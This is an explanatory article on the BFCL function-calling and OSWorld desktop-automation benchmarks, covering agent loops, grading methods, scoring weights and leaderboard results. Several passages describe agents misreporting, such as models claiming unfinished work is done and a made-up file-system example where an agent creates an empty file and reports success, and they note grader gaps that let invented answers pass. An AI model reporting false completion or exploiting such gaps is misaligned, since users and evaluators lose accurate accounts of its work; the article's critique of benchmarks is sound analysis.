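# Function-calling and desktop-automation benchmarks for AI agents: what BFCL and OSWorld scores measure and where they mislead

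## What these benchmarks are and how an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives an observation, acts on software, and repeats until it marks the task as finished or reaches its step limit. Agents use software in two main ways. In function calling, the model writes a short structured request that another program carries out. In computer use, the model works from screenshots and operates a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, much as a person would.

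Developers widely quote one benchmark for function calling and another for desktop automation. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. OSWorld checks whether an agent leaves a real desktop in the state the instruction required. Both scores are percentages that depend on many factors besides the model.

### One meeting, moved twice

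Suppose a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's budget review to Wednesday at ten. The calendar offers a function for the purpose. Along with the request, the model receives that function's schema, a machine-readable description of its name, its parameters and their types. Simplified, the schema might look like this:

```
move_event
  event_id        string, required     the event to move
  new_start       string, required     start time, YYYY-MM-DDTHH:MM
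  notify_guests   boolean, optional    default: false
```

The user gave no event ID. The model therefore calls a search function first and gets back Tuesday's entry, with the ID evt_204. Then it writes:

```
move_event(event_id="evt_204", new_start="2026-12-09T10:00")
```

This line is a function call, or tool call. So far it is only text, and the calendar has not changed. Execution requires a program outside the model to parse the line, pass it to the calendar service and return the result, which may be a confirmation or an error.

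The same job needs no schema when the model works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows and buttons that a person sees. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot of the desktop, and replies with an action, which is a mouse or keyboard command. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has models write these actions as lines of Python, such as `click(300, 540, button='right')` to right-click the pixel at those coordinates. To move the meeting, the model might double-click the event, wait for a screenshot of the editing form, click the date field, type the new date and press Save. The calendar may then show a prompt about emailing the guests, which requires another screenshot and another click. The job that took two function calls now takes eight or ten actions, and each one depends on the model reading the latest screenshot correctly.

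In both versions the model produces only text. The harness is the code around the model that supplies the prompts and tools, takes the screenshots, executes the commands, counts the steps and determines whether to retry after an error.

An agent can make a function call with the wrong ID or a badly formatted date, or click on the neighbouring event when working through the screen. For the strongest models, the choice between function calls and screen control now affects cost more than success, at least in ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The top models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools in place of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost.

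### The agent loop

Xie and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. Its five components $(S, O, A, T, R)$ are the states, observations, actions, transition function and reward function. At step $t$ the computer is in state $s_t \in S$, which covers every file, setting and open window. The agent receives only an observation $o_t \in O$, which contains the instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured list of the elements on the screen) or both. It then takes an action $a_t \in A$. The transition function $T: S \times A \to S$ gives the new state $s_{t+1}$, from which the harness takes the next observation.

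The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or reaches a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their experiments. The reward function $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$ then gives 1 for success, a fraction for partial success on some tasks, and 0 otherwise. Outputting FAIL on an impossible task also earns credit.

"Partially observable" means that what the agent sees may not show the true state of the system. For example, a calendar window can show the meeting on Wednesday even though the server has rejected the change. The loop lets a careful agent reload the page and check.

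Function calling fits the same scheme, with calls as actions and their results as observations. BFCL's simplest items test only the first action. The model receives a request and some function schemas and writes its call, which the grader checks without running it. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* because it scales to thousands of functions. The benchmark's later categories test the full loop of actions and observations. The paper found that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long-horizon reasoning.

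### Five parts behind every score

Every agent benchmark has a task, an environment the agent acts in, a harness, a grader that decides whether each attempt passed, and a rule for combining the grades into one score.

| Part | BFCL | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A request and the schemas of the available functions | An instruction, with files and windows prepared in advance |
| Environment | None where the grader only compares calls; working functions for longer tests | An Ubuntu Linux machine with real applications and an internet connection |
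| Harness | A "handler" for each model, which formats the prompt and reads the call | Code that delivers observations and executes mouse and keyboard commands |
| Grader | Comparison with accepted calls, and other checks for longer tests | Scripts that inspect the final state |
| Aggregate score | Overall accuracy across categories | Average result across tasks |

A published score depends on all five, as well as on the model. Even the list of tasks can vary. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, says on the benchmark's project page that it accepts results on all 369 tasks or on the 361 that don't use Google Drive. The environment can also change even if nobody edits the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that about a tenth of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet, so a redesigned website can make a task harder or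 impossible.

An agent's OSWorld score depends on its input, its step limit and the harness around the model, and the harness can matter most. In the original experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree. In the re-run results from XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it was allowed. Inside Agent S2.5, a framework that organises models into a planned workflow, o3 reached 56.0%.

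AI labs often disclose these choices in the small print of their launch pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with much longer tasks. According to the label beside the figure, this is a partial score, the average share of a task's weighted checkpoints that the agent met, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access, as they stood on 8 August 2026. Epoch AI charts binary completion on the same benchmark, which counts only tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. For the same runs, the binary score can never be higher than the partial score.

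According to its notes, OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, where prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT. It reports each model's best result across effort settings. For Anthropic's Claude models, it quotes scores from the official settings and excludes results Anthropic obtained with modified tasks and grading. Any of these differences can lead two accurate reports to give different "OSWorld 2.0 scores" for the same model.

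### Three ways of grading

A benchmark cannot rely on an agent's own report of whether it succeeded. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, models lost few points, mostly by misreading the page, but they usually reported the work as done anyway.

The cheapest alternative is to compare the call with a list of accepted answers. BFCL uses AST matching, which parses the call into an abstract syntax tree and checks the function name, parameters and values. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because a deterministic matcher avoids the cost and variance of using a language model as the grader. Comparing calls this way rejects correct answers that are missing from the list, and it doesn't show whether the call would have worked.

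OSWorld checks the final state instead. A script extracts the relevant file, setting or browser cookie and compares it with the goal. The agent can reach the right result by any route, which suits desktop software because most jobs there have several reasonable solutions. But the script can miss harm outside the items it inspects. An agent that correctly puts the budget review on Wednesday could still pass after deleting Thursday's interview.

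A person or a model judge can also assess the trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations and actions. This helps on live websites, whose internal records the tester usually cannot inspect. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), for example, uses a vision-language model to judge runs on two web benchmarks. The model receives the task description and the sequence of screenshots, then decides whether the agent finished the task. Such a judge can misread the evidence or miss something the screenshots do not show, such as whether a change reached the server.

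Trajectories show where an attempt went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges, built on some 67,000 human annotations, to mark each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method and 83.4% on OSWorld. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap is hard to interpret by itself. The diagnosis is more useful than the score, because an agent that makes typing errors needs a different fix from one that clicks in the wrong place, and a final-state check gives both a zero.

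### Where BFCL and OSWorld came from

BFCL grew out of Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model to write calls to APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. They tested it on APIBench, which they built from 1,645 machine-learning APIs. They checked its answers by matching syntax trees because ordinary software tests suited the task badly. More than 40 models could classify an image, so a request for an image classifier had many right answers, and running the code would not show whether the chosen API was equivalent to the reference.

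The leaderboard was public by March 2024, when the programmer Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the team's own Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. Patil and colleagues write that no standard test of function calling existed, because valid calls are hard to recognise automatically and varied, realistic functions are hard to collect. The earlier APIBench had covered only machine learning. The project's page on PyPI, the Python software index, titled *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions. The first tested single and parallel calls, the second added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

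XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024, by its own dating, with co-authors at Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions. Earlier tests were mainly of two kinds. Some used recorded demonstrations and accepted only one solution per task, so they marked down other correct solutions. Others let the agent act, but only within a particular application or domain, such as a few kinds of website. OSWorld runs ordinary applications in a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that testers can restore to a saved state after each attempt. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extends the OSWorld framework to Windows, names OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld as the first to build their tests around real operating systems. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24% of the tasks, while computer-science students unfamiliar with the software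 completed 72.36%.

Developers soon adopted both tests. *ChatGLM* (2024), the technical report on a Chinese model family, uses BFCL to argue that its GLM-4 model matched GPT-4 Turbo at function calling. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports its model's BFCL results by category, and *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) still describes BFCL as the standard benchmark for tool use. Anthropic was testing its computer-use system on OSWorld by October 2024.

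Companies have a commercial reason to use these benchmarks, because a shared test built by outsiders lets them compare their products with competitors', and automatic grading makes the comparison easy to repeat. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling computer use "a particularly important part of what's new", and the company released benchmark comparisons with its rivals the same day. Its announcement lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the jobs the model can take over. A table in R&D World (2026) also compares June's leading models. On OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition of OSWorld from July 2025, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%.

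By August 2026, an agent from a company in China's Zhejiang province had topped the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, according to a local news report, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026). Better models account for only part of the rise from 12.24%, because the 2025 repairs altered most of the task instructions and grading scripts, and harnesses changed too. Even so, when the best scores were near 70%, Epoch AI attributed much of the rise to real improvement in computer use.

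## How BFCL grades a single function call

A single-turn BFCL item consists of a user's request, the schemas of one or more functions, and an answer key that the model never sees. The model replies once, and the grader compares the reply with the key.

BFCL's grading code is public, and Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, contains a copy of the version 3 grader. The grader first checks the function's name, then whether the required parameters are present, then the type and value of each argument, and finally whether the model was allowed to omit any parameters it left out.

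### An example item

Suppose the calendar also offers a function that shifts a meeting by some number of hours, and the user writes: "Move evt_204 two hours earlier and tell Ana and Raj." A made-up item for this request, in a simplified version of BFCL's format, might look like this:

```
Schema: shift_event
  event_id   string, required             the event to move
  offset     string, required             how far to move it, e.g. "3h" or "-3h"
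  notify     array of strings, required   guests to tell
  silent     boolean, optional            default: false

Answer key: shift_event
  event_id   ["evt_204"]
  offset     ["-2h"]
  notify     [["Ana", "Raj"]]
  silent     ["", false]
```

The key lists the accepted values for each parameter. The empty string in the last row means the model may omit `silent`.

Real items can be just as short. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a UK government port of part of the benchmark, includes one in which the user asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time. The schema describes a function with an integer `n`, an integer `k` and a decimal `p`, and the expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to match each number to its parameter and convert 60% to 0.6, but it doesn't have to calculate the probability.

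### From prompt to syntax tree

BFCL can give a model the function schemas in two ways. In native function-calling mode, the harness passes them through a dedicated field of the provider's API, and the provider returns the call as structured data. In prompt mode, the harness writes the schemas into the prompt as text, explains the required output format, and extracts the call from the model's text reply. Prompt mode can test models that have no built-in support for tools.

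Prompt mode also tests whether the model can follow a format. In the version that *Notation Matters* adapted for its experiments, the system prompt contains an explanation of the format, the list of tools and a template with placeholders. The parser treats the whole reply as the call, so a correct call fails if the model writes a sentence before it.

Native mode also has formatting problems. For example, some models don't accept function names that contain dots, so EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes BFCL, has a setting that converts dots to underscores.

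Each BFCL score is for a model in one mode, native or prompt, and the same model can have an entry in each. BFCL's software package on PyPI marks native entries with the suffix "-FC". Native mode has not always scored highest. *Hammer* (2024), a paper on small function-calling models, reproduces part of the leaderboard from September 2024, when OpenAI models in prompt mode held the top five places.

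The next step is parsing. For a written reply, the Llama Stack copy removes line breaks, adds outer square brackets if they are missing, and passes the text to Python's parser. It then extracts the function name and named arguments from the resulting syntax tree, discarding the order of the arguments and the spacing between them. The code also evaluates arithmetic, so `p=3/5` becomes 0.6.

The parser collects only named arguments, or a dictionary of them. The call `shift_event("evt_204", "-2h", ["Ana", "Raj"])` is valid Python, and many programmers would write it that way, but it reaches the next stage with no arguments and fails because the required parameters are missing.

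### Comparing the call with the key

The grader first counts the calls. If the answer key expects one call, a reply with two fails even if the first is correct. The function name must then match, and every required parameter must be present. The call also fails if it includes an argument that isn't in both the schema and the answer key, even if the argument is harmless.

Each remaining argument must have the right type and an accepted value. For Python items, the rules are:

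| Type | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| String | Equal to an accepted string after the grader converts both to lower case and removes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^` |
| Integer | Exactly equal; `20.0` and `"20"` both fail where the key has `20` |
| Decimal number | Exactly equal, with no rounding tolerance; a whole number is allowed |
| Boolean | Exactly equal; the text `"true"` fails |
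| List | The same elements in the same order, with strings compared as above |
| Dictionary | The same keys in any order, each with an accepted value; keys marked optional may be absent |
| List of dictionaries | The same number of dictionaries in the same order |

The string rule keeps a model from losing a point for writing "April 1,2024" without a space after the comma. It ignores differences in spacing and punctuation but doesn't account for meaning. "2026/12/09T10:00" matches "2026-12-09T10:00", but "2026-12-09 10:00" does not, because the rule doesn't remove the letter T. "IL" matches "Illinois" only if the answer key lists both.

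According to a comment in BFCL's code, the dictionary check does not work for dictionaries inside other dictionaries, but the dataset contained none when the comment was written. Type checking of lists also stops one level down.

Finally, the grader accepts a missing optional parameter only if the answer key contains the empty-string marker for it. It does not check the schema to see whether the default would have the same effect. If the key for `silent` listed only `false`, a model that omitted the parameter would fail, even though the calendar would have behaved the same way.

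Here is what these rules do with three replies to the request about Ana and Raj:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| `shift_event(event_id="evt_204", offset="-2h", notify=["Ana", "Raj"])` | Pass |
| `shift_event(event_id="evt_204", offset="-2h", notify=["Raj", "Ana"])` | Fail |
| `shift_event(event_id="evt_204", offset="2h", notify=["Ana", "Raj"])` | Pass |

The second reply notifies the same two people of the same change but lists them in a different order from the key. The third moves the meeting two hours *later*, but it passes because the clean-up removes the hyphen, so "-2h" and "2h" become the same string.

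The same rule treats the string "1.5" as equal to "15", and the date "1/12/2026" as equal to "11/2/2026". These errors occur only when punctuation inside a string carries meaning. If the schema had asked for the hours as a number, the grader would have distinguished -2 from 2. A good schema would probably use a number there anyway, but many real functions take dates, versions and amounts as text.

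### The single-turn categories

BFCL sorts its single-turn items by how many functions the model sees and how many calls it should make. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the number of items in each group:

| Category | What the model sees | Expected reply | Curated items | Live items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One function | One call | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | Several functions | One call | 200 | 1,053 |
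| Parallel | One function | Several calls | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel-multiple | Several functions | Several calls | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | No suitable function | No call | 240 | 884 |
| Relevance | A suitable function | Any call | none | 16 |

These 3,641 items make up about 70% of the benchmark's 5,106 but count for much less than 70% of the overall score.

Experts wrote the curated items for controlled tests. The live items are called "live" because their requests came from outside contributors. They were added in BFCL's second version, which Gorilla released in August 2024. For these items too, the grader compares the model's calls with an answer key and doesn't run them.

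Live requests are messier than curated ones, and some are much longer. The longest live irrelevance prompt has 10,805 characters, compared with 203 for the longest curated one. The live categories also differ greatly in size, with 1,053 items in the multiple category and only 16 in the parallel one, so a single item changes the parallel score by more than six percentage points. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* lists a live parallel score of 43.75% for its model, which is seven items out of 16.

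Of the 550 curated simple items, 400 use Python, 100 use Java and 50 use JavaScript. For Java and JavaScript, the model must supply each argument as a string of source code, which the grader converts before comparing. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) questioned whether these items fairly measure how well a model follows each language's conventions, such as how to create an object. A model can lose points on these items for unfamiliar syntax even when it chooses the right function and values.

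Parallel items need an extra grading step because independent calls can run in any order. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a BFCL request for the sales tax on three purchases, one each in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The correct reply calls the same function three times, with the cities in any order.

The grader first checks that the model made the right number of calls. It then takes the first entry in the answer key and searches the model's calls for one that passes all the checks. If it finds one, it sets that call aside and goes on to the next entry. The item passes only if every entry has a matching call, a rule that *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) calls "all-or-nothing". A model that gets two of three tax calculations right therefore scores the same on the item as one that gets none right.

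The grader never changes a pairing once it has made one, so it can fail a correct reply. Suppose the first entry in the key accepts either of the model's two calls, but the second accepts only one of them. If the grader pairs that call with the first entry, it has no match left for the second and fails the reply. This can happen only when the same call satisfies two entries, so it is probably rare.

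For at least some models, much of the difficulty is making the right number of calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models trained on three different datasets and sorts their errors on the 200 parallel-multiple items. The model trained on the ToolAce dataset made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of items, compared with 10% and 5.5% for the other two models. Each model made the right number of calls but got a name or value wrong on 7% to 10% of items. Replies that the parser couldn't read were rare.

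### Knowing when not to call

BFCL's irrelevance items test whether a model avoids calling a function that doesn't fit the user's request. In one item, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of ten metres and a height of five, and the only available function calculates body mass index. The model passes if it makes no call.

The grader checks only whether the reply contains a function call. It ignores any text the model writes instead, so "25 square metres" and "40 square metres" both pass. A reply that the parser can't read also counts as no call, so a model could pass by attempting to call the body-mass function but leaving out the closing parenthesis.

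Models tend to fail when a function sounds close to the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that its model called `lawsuit_search` for the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". The model made unwanted calls on 17 of the 240 curated items, compared with 11 and 6 for the two models trained on other data. All of these errors involved a function whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. Some of these cases are judgement calls, since a person with no better tool might also try searching lawsuits.

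Relevance items test for the opposite mistake, failing to call a function when a suitable one is available. The grader accepts any call it can parse, even one with the wrong function or nonsensical arguments. Each score therefore means little on its own, since a model that always makes a call would score 100% on relevance and zero on irrelevance, and a model that never does would get the reverse.

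The September 2024 leaderboard shows the trade-off. One version of GPT-4 made a call on 97.6% of relevance items but refrained on only 61.4% of irrelevance items. GPT-4o mini was more even, at 80.5% and 79.2%. There are now 1,124 irrelevance items and only 16 relevance items, and according to EvalScope, the relevance items do not count towards the final score. An overcautious model still loses points in the other categories, where a missing call is marked wrong.

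### Why compare calls when you could run them?

Running the call seems like a more natural test, and BFCL used to do it for some items, including the die question. The code, which is still in the Llama Stack copy, shows how awkward the method was. Some functions needed API keys, and an error message warns that results will be inaccurate without them. The code also waits two seconds before each request to one mapping service.

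Grading by execution was not always stricter. Some answers, such as current prices, change daily, so the grading code accepted numbers within 20% of a stored result. For calls to web services, it checked that the request succeeded and that the reply had the expected structure. A weather request for the wrong city could pass because the reply would have the same fields. EvalScope's list of version 4 categories includes no single-turn items graded by execution.

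Matching avoids the API keys, the waiting and the stale answers. It also works for functions that nobody outside a company can run, which matters because BFCL takes contributions from businesses. Agarwal and colleagues faced the same problem when they built a system that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. Their data covered thousands of functions, many of them private, so they judged execution infeasible. They also tried a language model as the judge, but it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often approved calls with subtly wrong values.

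BFCL's package generates replies and grades them in separate steps, and the matcher is deterministic, so anyone who doubts the grades can check them by regrading a saved set of replies.

Agarwal and colleagues compared BFCL's matcher with their own more lenient one, which ignores the order of lists and accepts close paraphrases. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL items answered by GPT-5.3-chat, BFCL's matcher gave an accuracy of 84.1% and the lenient one gave 86.7%. They disagreed on 73 items, about 3%, and BFCL's matcher rejected the answer in 67 of those. Strict matching therefore lowers a strong model's score by a few points on BFCL's own questions.

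Both matchers look only at the text of the call, so comparing them can't show how often an approved call would have failed in use. The disagreement can be much larger when people judge the outcome. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 BFCL verdicts and disagreed with 40, though the failures the paper describes come from multi-turn tasks.

The agreement also depends on answer keys written with this matcher in mind. On four other function-calling datasets, BFCL's matcher scored the same model between 0% and 60%, while the lenient matcher scored it between 53% and 88%. Many of the rejected calls were fine. For example, some schemas used the standard type name "object", which BFCL's code doesn't recognise, so it marked the whole item wrong. A company that runs BFCL's grader on its own functions could easily mistake a capable model for a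 poor one.

The older leaderboard reported both matching and execution scores, so it allows a more direct comparison. Across 12 models in the table that *Hammer* reproduces, the two scores correlate at about 0.63. Hammer-7B had the best execution score of the 12, at 89.7%, but came seventh on matching, at 78.7%. Some of the difference is due to the two scores coming from different questions. Still, a gap of two or three points in matching scores is weak evidence about which model's calls would run better.

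Even a perfect matcher would not check the state of the system the call is meant to change. A `shift_event` call with every argument right passes even if evt_204 was cancelled this morning, the user has no permission to move it, or Raj has another meeting at the new time. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own BFCL experiments, in which each function simply returned the arguments it received. It says the results measure how accurately models write arguments and may not carry over to work where one call depends on what the last one returned. BFCL's multi-turn tests address this by using simulated services that execute each call and send back a result.

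## How BFCL grades longer tool use and computes its overall score

Gorilla announced the multi-turn tests on 21 September 2024 as the third version of BFCL. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists vehicle control, trading, travel booking and file systems among the simulated services. *RC-GRPO* (2026) also describes support tickets, a mock social network and maths tools.

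Each item has a starting state, a sequence of user messages written in advance, and a reference solution. The model gets the first message and starts making calls, receiving each result before it makes the next call. When it replies without a valid call, the turn ends and the harness sends the next message. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a model that takes more than 20 steps in one turn fails.

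### One failure, step by step

In this made-up item, the simulated file system contains a file called `budget.txt`. The user first asks the model to create a folder named `reports` and move the file into it. The model calls `mkdir` and then `mv`, and both calls succeed.

The user next asks the model to rename the file to `budget_final.txt`. The model calls `mv` again but looks in the original folder, so the simulator returns an error. It could recover by looking inside `reports` and trying again, and the failed attempt would not count against it. Instead it calls `touch`, which creates an empty file with the right name, and tells the user the job is done.

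At the end of each turn, the grader compares the state of the simulated service with the expected state:

```
Expected                     Actual
reports/                     budget_final.txt  (empty)
  budget_final.txt           reports/
                               budget.txt
```

The two differ, so the item fails at the second turn. Every graded turn has to pass, so the model can't change that result later.

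Suppose the third message asks how many lines the file has. Counting lines doesn't change the state, so a model that invented a number would still pass a check of the state. EvalScope describes a second check for such cases, which requires the model's calls to include the minimum needed to do the job but allows extra calls.

Kovalenko (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, instead describes a grader that checks only the final state, not the calls that led to it. EvalScope's account fits better with *Forethought* (2026), whose annotators reviewed failed attempts by hand and found that some had reached the right state by another valid route. A grader that compared only states would have passed those attempts. On either account, extra calls don't lower the score, so a model that lists the same folder five times before moving a file scores the same as one that moves it immediately.

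Because a model must pass every turn, these items are much harder than single calls. The 200 items in the base category have 734 reference turns, or nearly four each. If a model had an independent 90% chance of handling each turn correctly, it would pass a four-turn item 66% of the time.

### Missing functions, missing parameters and long context

BFCL has four multi-turn categories of 200 items each. In the base category, the model can always find the information it needs in the conversation, in earlier results or in the simulated service. The team's dataset card, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (2024), describes how the other three make the work harder. Applied to the file example, they would look like this:

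| Category | What changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | `mv` is unavailable when the user asks for the new name, and the harness supplies it a turn later | Explain that it can't rename the file yet |
| Missing parameter | The user asks for a new name without giving one, and gives it a turn later | Ask for the name |
| Long context | The folder also contains hundreds of other files | Find the right file and carry on |

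The first two are supposed to test whether a model recognises that it can't proceed. But as *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) points out, the grader skips the turn in which something is missing, so a model gets no credit for asking for the new name and no immediate penalty for making one up. The remaining turns decide the result. A guess can still make the model fail if it leaves the files in the wrong state for the next comparison, but a harmless guess isn't penalised.

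The paper examined this after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 34.0% on the 800 multi-turn items, below open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. It introduced an alternative measure that pairs situations where the model should ask with situations where it should act. A model that always asks or always acts scores 50 on this measure. One of the paper's interventions changed the official score without detectably changing how well models chose between asking and acting.

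A model can also lose points for being cautious when nothing is missing. The user's messages are fixed, so a model that asks "Shall I delete these three files?" gets no answer, and Kovalenko found that it fails the turn. In 322 of the base category's 734 reference turns, about 44%, the reference solution does something destructive without asking for confirmation. Two people and two language models judged which of the 128 functions had destructive effects.

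Whether this is a flaw depends on the job. If the user has clearly asked the agent to delete a file, a request for confirmation may just be annoying. But many companies would still want an agent to confirm before it spends money, and BFCL marks that behaviour as a failure. Kovalenko's scorer can replay saved BFCL runs and report unrequested destructive calls and duplicate writes beside the official score.

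Some of the 800 items also overlap. According to the dataset card, the missing-function items require essentially the same sequence of actions as the base items, so a model that struggles with one booking scenario can lose points for it more than once.

### Web search and memory

Version 4, announced on 17 July 2025, added two kinds of test that BFCL calls agentic, along with a study of prompt formats.

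The web-search questions need several lookups, each building on the last. One item starts from *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2024, Donald Trump. The model has to find where he finished his undergraduate degree, who is president of that university, and where that president studied as an undergraduate. The grader compares the final answer with a short reference answer, here the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and doesn't assess the searches.

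The model has one tool for searching and another for opening pages. BFCL tests the model on 100 questions with text snippets in the search results and 100 without. The two sets appear to contain the same questions, since their prompt lengths match. Without snippets, the model has to open pages to learn more than the list of results shows. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 57% with snippets and 36% without.

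These tests use the live web, so conditions can change between runs. If the University of Pennsylvania appoints a new president, the stored answer to the *Time* question will be out of date. BFCL's standard setup uses SerpAPI, a paid search service, and according to EvalScope, every result may be zero if the account runs out of credit. Testers can also switch search providers. AgenticQwen, for example, used Google Search and a separate service for reading pages.

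For the memory tests, the harness first sends a series of requests that fill the model's memory. It then asks questions whose answers should be there. The same 155 questions appear with three kinds of store:

- A **key-value store** keeps each piece of information under a name, like a labelled drawer.
- A **vector store** lets the model search for passages with a similar meaning to its query.
- A **recursive summary** is a single running text that the model updates as it learns more.

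The choice of store can greatly affect the score. In the AgenticQwen results, Qwen3-235B scored 14.2% with the key-value store, 15.5% with the vector store and 47.1% with the summary. A running summary probably helps because the model doesn't have to work out what to look up. BFCL again grades the final answer, so you can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model failed to save the fact or failed to find it later.

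Training a model for function calling does not necessarily help with either test. The *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025) lists agentic scores of 6.3% for watt-tool-8B and 7.4% for xLAM-2-3b, both specialised models. The report's own model reached 15.1% after reinforcement learning on synthetic multi-turn conversations.

The third addition, format sensitivity, measures how much a model's accuracy changes with the way the prompt presents the functions and the format it requires for calls. It does not count toward the overall score.

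### The formula

EvalScope divides version 4 into 22 categories, which BFCL combines into five groups:

$$
\text{Overall} = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1L + 0.1N + 0.1H
$$

Here $A$ is the agentic score, $M$ is multi-turn, $L$ is live single-turn, $N$ is curated ("non-live") single-turn, and $H$ is irrelevance, which EvalScope labels "hallucination". The agentic score is itself an average:

$$
A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{web search} + \text{memory}\right)
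$$

Web search is the average of its two variants, and memory is the average of its three stores.

Web search and memory make up 13% of the items but 40% of the overall score, while single-turn items, the large majority, count for 30%. Items are also weighted unevenly within groups. EvalScope's sample results show that the curated group averages Python, Java and JavaScript into one "simple" score, then averages that with three other categories. Each of the 50 JavaScript items therefore counts as much as eight of the 400 Python items.

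The table shows how far a single item can move a score, in percentage points:

| Category | Items | Effect on category score | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live relevance | 16 | 6.25 | None |
| Simple, JavaScript | 50 | 2.00 | 0.017 |
| Web search, each variant | 100 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Memory, each store | 155 | 0.65 | 0.043 |
| Multi-turn, each category | 200 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| Simple, Python | 400 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
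| Live multiple | 1,053 | 0.09 | Less than 0.01 |

One more correct answer on live relevance adds as much to a model's score as about 66 more on live multiple. In the overall score, one web-search question counts as much as 48 simple Python items.

The weights can also decide which model comes first. Take two models with these invented scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40 | 60 |
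| Multi-turn | 50 | 45 |
| Live | 82 | 72 |
| Non-live | 90 | 80 |
| Irrelevance | 88 | 80 |
| **Overall, BFCL weights** | **57.0** | **60.7** |
| **Overall, equal weights** | **70.0** | **67.4** |

Model A scores higher in four of the five groups and would come out ahead if the groups counted equally. Under BFCL's weights, Model B's lead in the agentic group gives it the higher overall score.

The weights can change the order of real entries. GPT-5.2 leads Qwen3-235B on the official leaderboard, 55.9% to 52.2%, but with equal weights Qwen3-235B would lead, 65.5% to 64.1%. BFCL's weights make sense for someone building a research assistant that searches and remembers. A company that only needs to turn customer requests into single calls would learn more from the live score.

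According to PyPI, BFCL's software counts any category the tester didn't run as zero in the summary scores. A model tested without web search can therefore score at most 80% overall. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) drops web search and rescales the other weights, and warns that the result isn't comparable with the official score. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) runs only the 4,441 items that need neither web search nor memory, and reports each group separately.

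### Where models stand

The most recent standings date from 12 April 2026. LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), a third-party tracker, copied them from the official leaderboard on 26 October. The top three scores in the tracker are 77.5%, 73.2% and 72.5%, but it has no category results for them. The table shows a selection of the entries that do have a breakdown, with all figures in per cent:

| Model and mode | Overall | Web search | Memory | Multi-turn | Non-live | Live | Irrelevance |
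|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, native | 72.4 | 77.5 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 87.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, native | 69.6 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 88.3 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| o3, prompt | 63.1 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 62.3 | 81.9 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
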